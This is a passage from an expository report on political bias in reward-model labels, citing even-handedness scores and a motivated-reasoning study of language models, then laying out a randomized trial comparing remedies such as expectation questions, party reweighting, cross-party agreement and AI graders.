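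Newer Claude models score near the top of the scale. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April. In September, Anthropic reported 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. The score was higher mainly because Mythos 5.1 was fairer when asked to write humorous stories arguing for a political position or to convince the user of one. Anthropic also noted that routine updates to the evaluation had changed older models' scores, so comparisons across reports are rough.

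The reported even-handedness score reached 99% for three newer models in October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The automated news site ran its own 36 pairs of mirrored prompts through two of the three models, and graders from other developers judged 34 to 36 pairs even-handed. A test that small can't distinguish 99% from 90%.

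None of these tests measures whether an answer is right. A chatbot could write equally good essays for both parties and still forecast too many Democratic wins. A grader could be good at spotting unequal treatment but poor at judging which of two forecasts has better evidence.

Some evidence supports that second worry. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the materials from four political experiments. People in the original experiments had shifted their opinions when, for example, they learned which party's leaders backed a policy. The models' average answers across conditions did not follow the same pattern as people's. Only two correlations with the human results were positive and significant, and neither remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The models also judged the strength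 of arguments inaccurately, and their answers varied less than people's.

This result is mildly encouraging about partisan hopes, but a model that doesn't reason like a partisan may still lean consistently to one side. The models tested were also small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so today's graders may judge arguments much better.

Giving the grader a political identity seems to be a mistake. Pate and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dash and colleagues in which models assigned traits such as a political affiliation imitated motivated reasoning that fit those traits. A company that replaced its human raters with 50 simulated Democrats and 50 simulated Republicans would recreate the bias it wanted to remove, in a form that may not match real partisans.

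The AI arm should therefore include two graders with no persona, from different developers, neither of which wrote the answers. Each grader should see every pair in both orders, and the company should record a tie if the grader's choice changes. As a side test, the company can rerun some pairs with a Democratic persona, a Republican persona, and each persona plus an instruction to ignore party. If the graders' choices still differ between the two personas with the instruction, the company shouldn't rely on such instructions to remove bias.

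### Running the trial

The arms differ a good deal in what they cost and how they are likely to fail:

| Arm | Cost | Data needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-choice question | Ordinary rating costs | Choices | Raters' hopes enter the labels |
| Expectation question | Slightly slower rating, plus a panel to check predictions about values | Predictions and later results | Raters expect what they hope for |
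| Pool reweighted by party | No new ratings, but some lost precision | Each rater's party | Unequal or shared hopes remain |
| Cross-party agreement | Many ratings per pair | Each rater's party, with several raters from both parties on every pair | A true answer can tie with a popular false one |
| Separate writers and raters | Little beyond reassigning prompts | Identifiers for writers and raters | Raters still have hopes of their own |
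| Written criteria with sources | Slowest rating, plus finding the sources | Sources for every pair | Hope affects the criteria that need judgment |
| AI grader | Cheapest per label | A written standard and a sample checked by people | One grader's lean affects every label |

The material should come in three blocks. The first is forecasts, which raters must judge before anyone knows the result, so an AI grader can't look up the winner either. The company measures accuracy once the results are known. The second block is settled facts with partisan implications, such as whether unemployment fell under a particular president, chosen so that each party would welcome half of the true answers. The third is value questions, which have no correct answer and need a separate analysis.

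The first two blocks each need two kinds of pair. Mirrored pairs measure bias, but they can't show whether raters recognise a better answer, because neither answer is better. The company should add unequal pairs, in which one answer has clearly stronger evidence or is true, and make the stronger answer favour each party equally often.

Three hundred races on one night provide fewer than 300 independent tests, because the polls can err in the same direction in all of them. If they overstate Democratic support, an arm that leans Republican will look accurate by luck. Adding forecasts about inflation, court rulings and other events would help, as would repeating the trial at a second election.

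The company should assign raters to groups at random within each party, so every group has the same 70/30 split, and show each rater only one version of the task. The earlier survey of hopes and expectations applies here too. Detecting that a remedy has halved a 10-point gap takes roughly 700 raters per group in this pool, about eight times as many as detecting the gap itself. Only five groups need people: control, expectation, criteria, prompt authors and the raters who replace them.

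Each arm then gets its own reward model, trained from the same base model with the same settings and number of political pairs. If the strict agreement rule keeps only 40% of its pairs, the reward models for the arms compared with it should train on a random 40% of theirs. All the arms can share one large set of non-political ratings, which teaches the reward models what a competent answer looks like. Training each model several times with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

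### Four outcomes

The *partisan gap* on mirrored pairs shows whether a remedy changes how raters judge. It can't be used to evaluate reweighting or the agreement rule, because both reuse the control arm's choices. It also can't be used to evaluate an AI grader, because the grader has no party.

*Accuracy* is the share of chosen answers that turn out to be true. For forecasts, the company should also report how often the answer chosen in each arm had the stronger evidence, since a well-supported forecast can still be wrong.

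The *score gap* is the finished reward model's score for the Democratic answer minus its score for the Republican answer, averaged over mirrored pairs about races and topics absent from training. The company should measure it with neutral prompts and prompts from Democratic and Republican users, because separating writers from raters should mainly reduce agreement with the user. Training on different labels can stretch the whole scale of scores, so the company should divide each gap by the typical difference between a good and a bad non-political answer.

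The last outcome is the *lean after best-of-N selection*. One language model writes 16 answers to each of several hundred neutral prompts, and we select the answer that each reward model scores highest from the same 16. If 50% of all the answers forecast a Democratic win but 58% of the selected ones do, selection has added a lean of 8 percentage points. This outcome is the closest to what users would see, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

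The company can compare three of the six remedies with a control on the partisan gap, and all six on the other three outcomes, which makes 21 comparisons. If no remedy had any effect, about one comparison would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. The company should therefore choose its main test in advance. A sensible one is whether the lean after best-of-N selection moves closer to zero while accuracy falls by no more than, say, 2 points.

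### When the outcomes disagree

A smaller gap with lower accuracy is the result most likely to mislead. Suppose the control arm has a 30-point gap and its raters choose the better answer in 70% of unequal pairs, while the expectation arm has a 15-point gap and its raters choose the better answer in 60%. This could mean that the new question halved the bias but made raters less accurate, or that half the raters found the question confusing and clicked at random. The company can use the audit's regression to help distinguish these explanations if it also fits the regression to the unequal pairs. Random clicking would shrink the effects of hope and quality by similar proportions, whereas a real reduction in bias would shrink the effect of hope and leave the effect of quality mostly intact.

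The opposite result, higher accuracy with the same gap, would still be useful. Written criteria might help both Democrats and Republicans notice a misquoted poll without making either group less hopeful. The company could then also reweight those ratings by party, since the two remedies address different parts of the problem.

If the gap in the ratings shrinks but the reward model's partisan lean does not, the raters' hopes were probably not the main source of the lean, and the base model is a more likely one. If the average score gap is near zero but best-of-N selection still favours one party, a few answers with unusually high scores may be responsible, and someone should read them.

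A lean can also disappear because the selected answers call every race a toss-up. This is most likely to happen in the cross-party arm. The company should count how often each reward model selects a toss-up answer, especially in races where one candidate was well ahead.

On value questions, a smaller partisan gap isn't a success if the disagreement was real. The company should compare each arm's labels with the choices of a separate, representative panel and prefer the arm whose labels match those choices most closely, even if another arm does best on forecasts.
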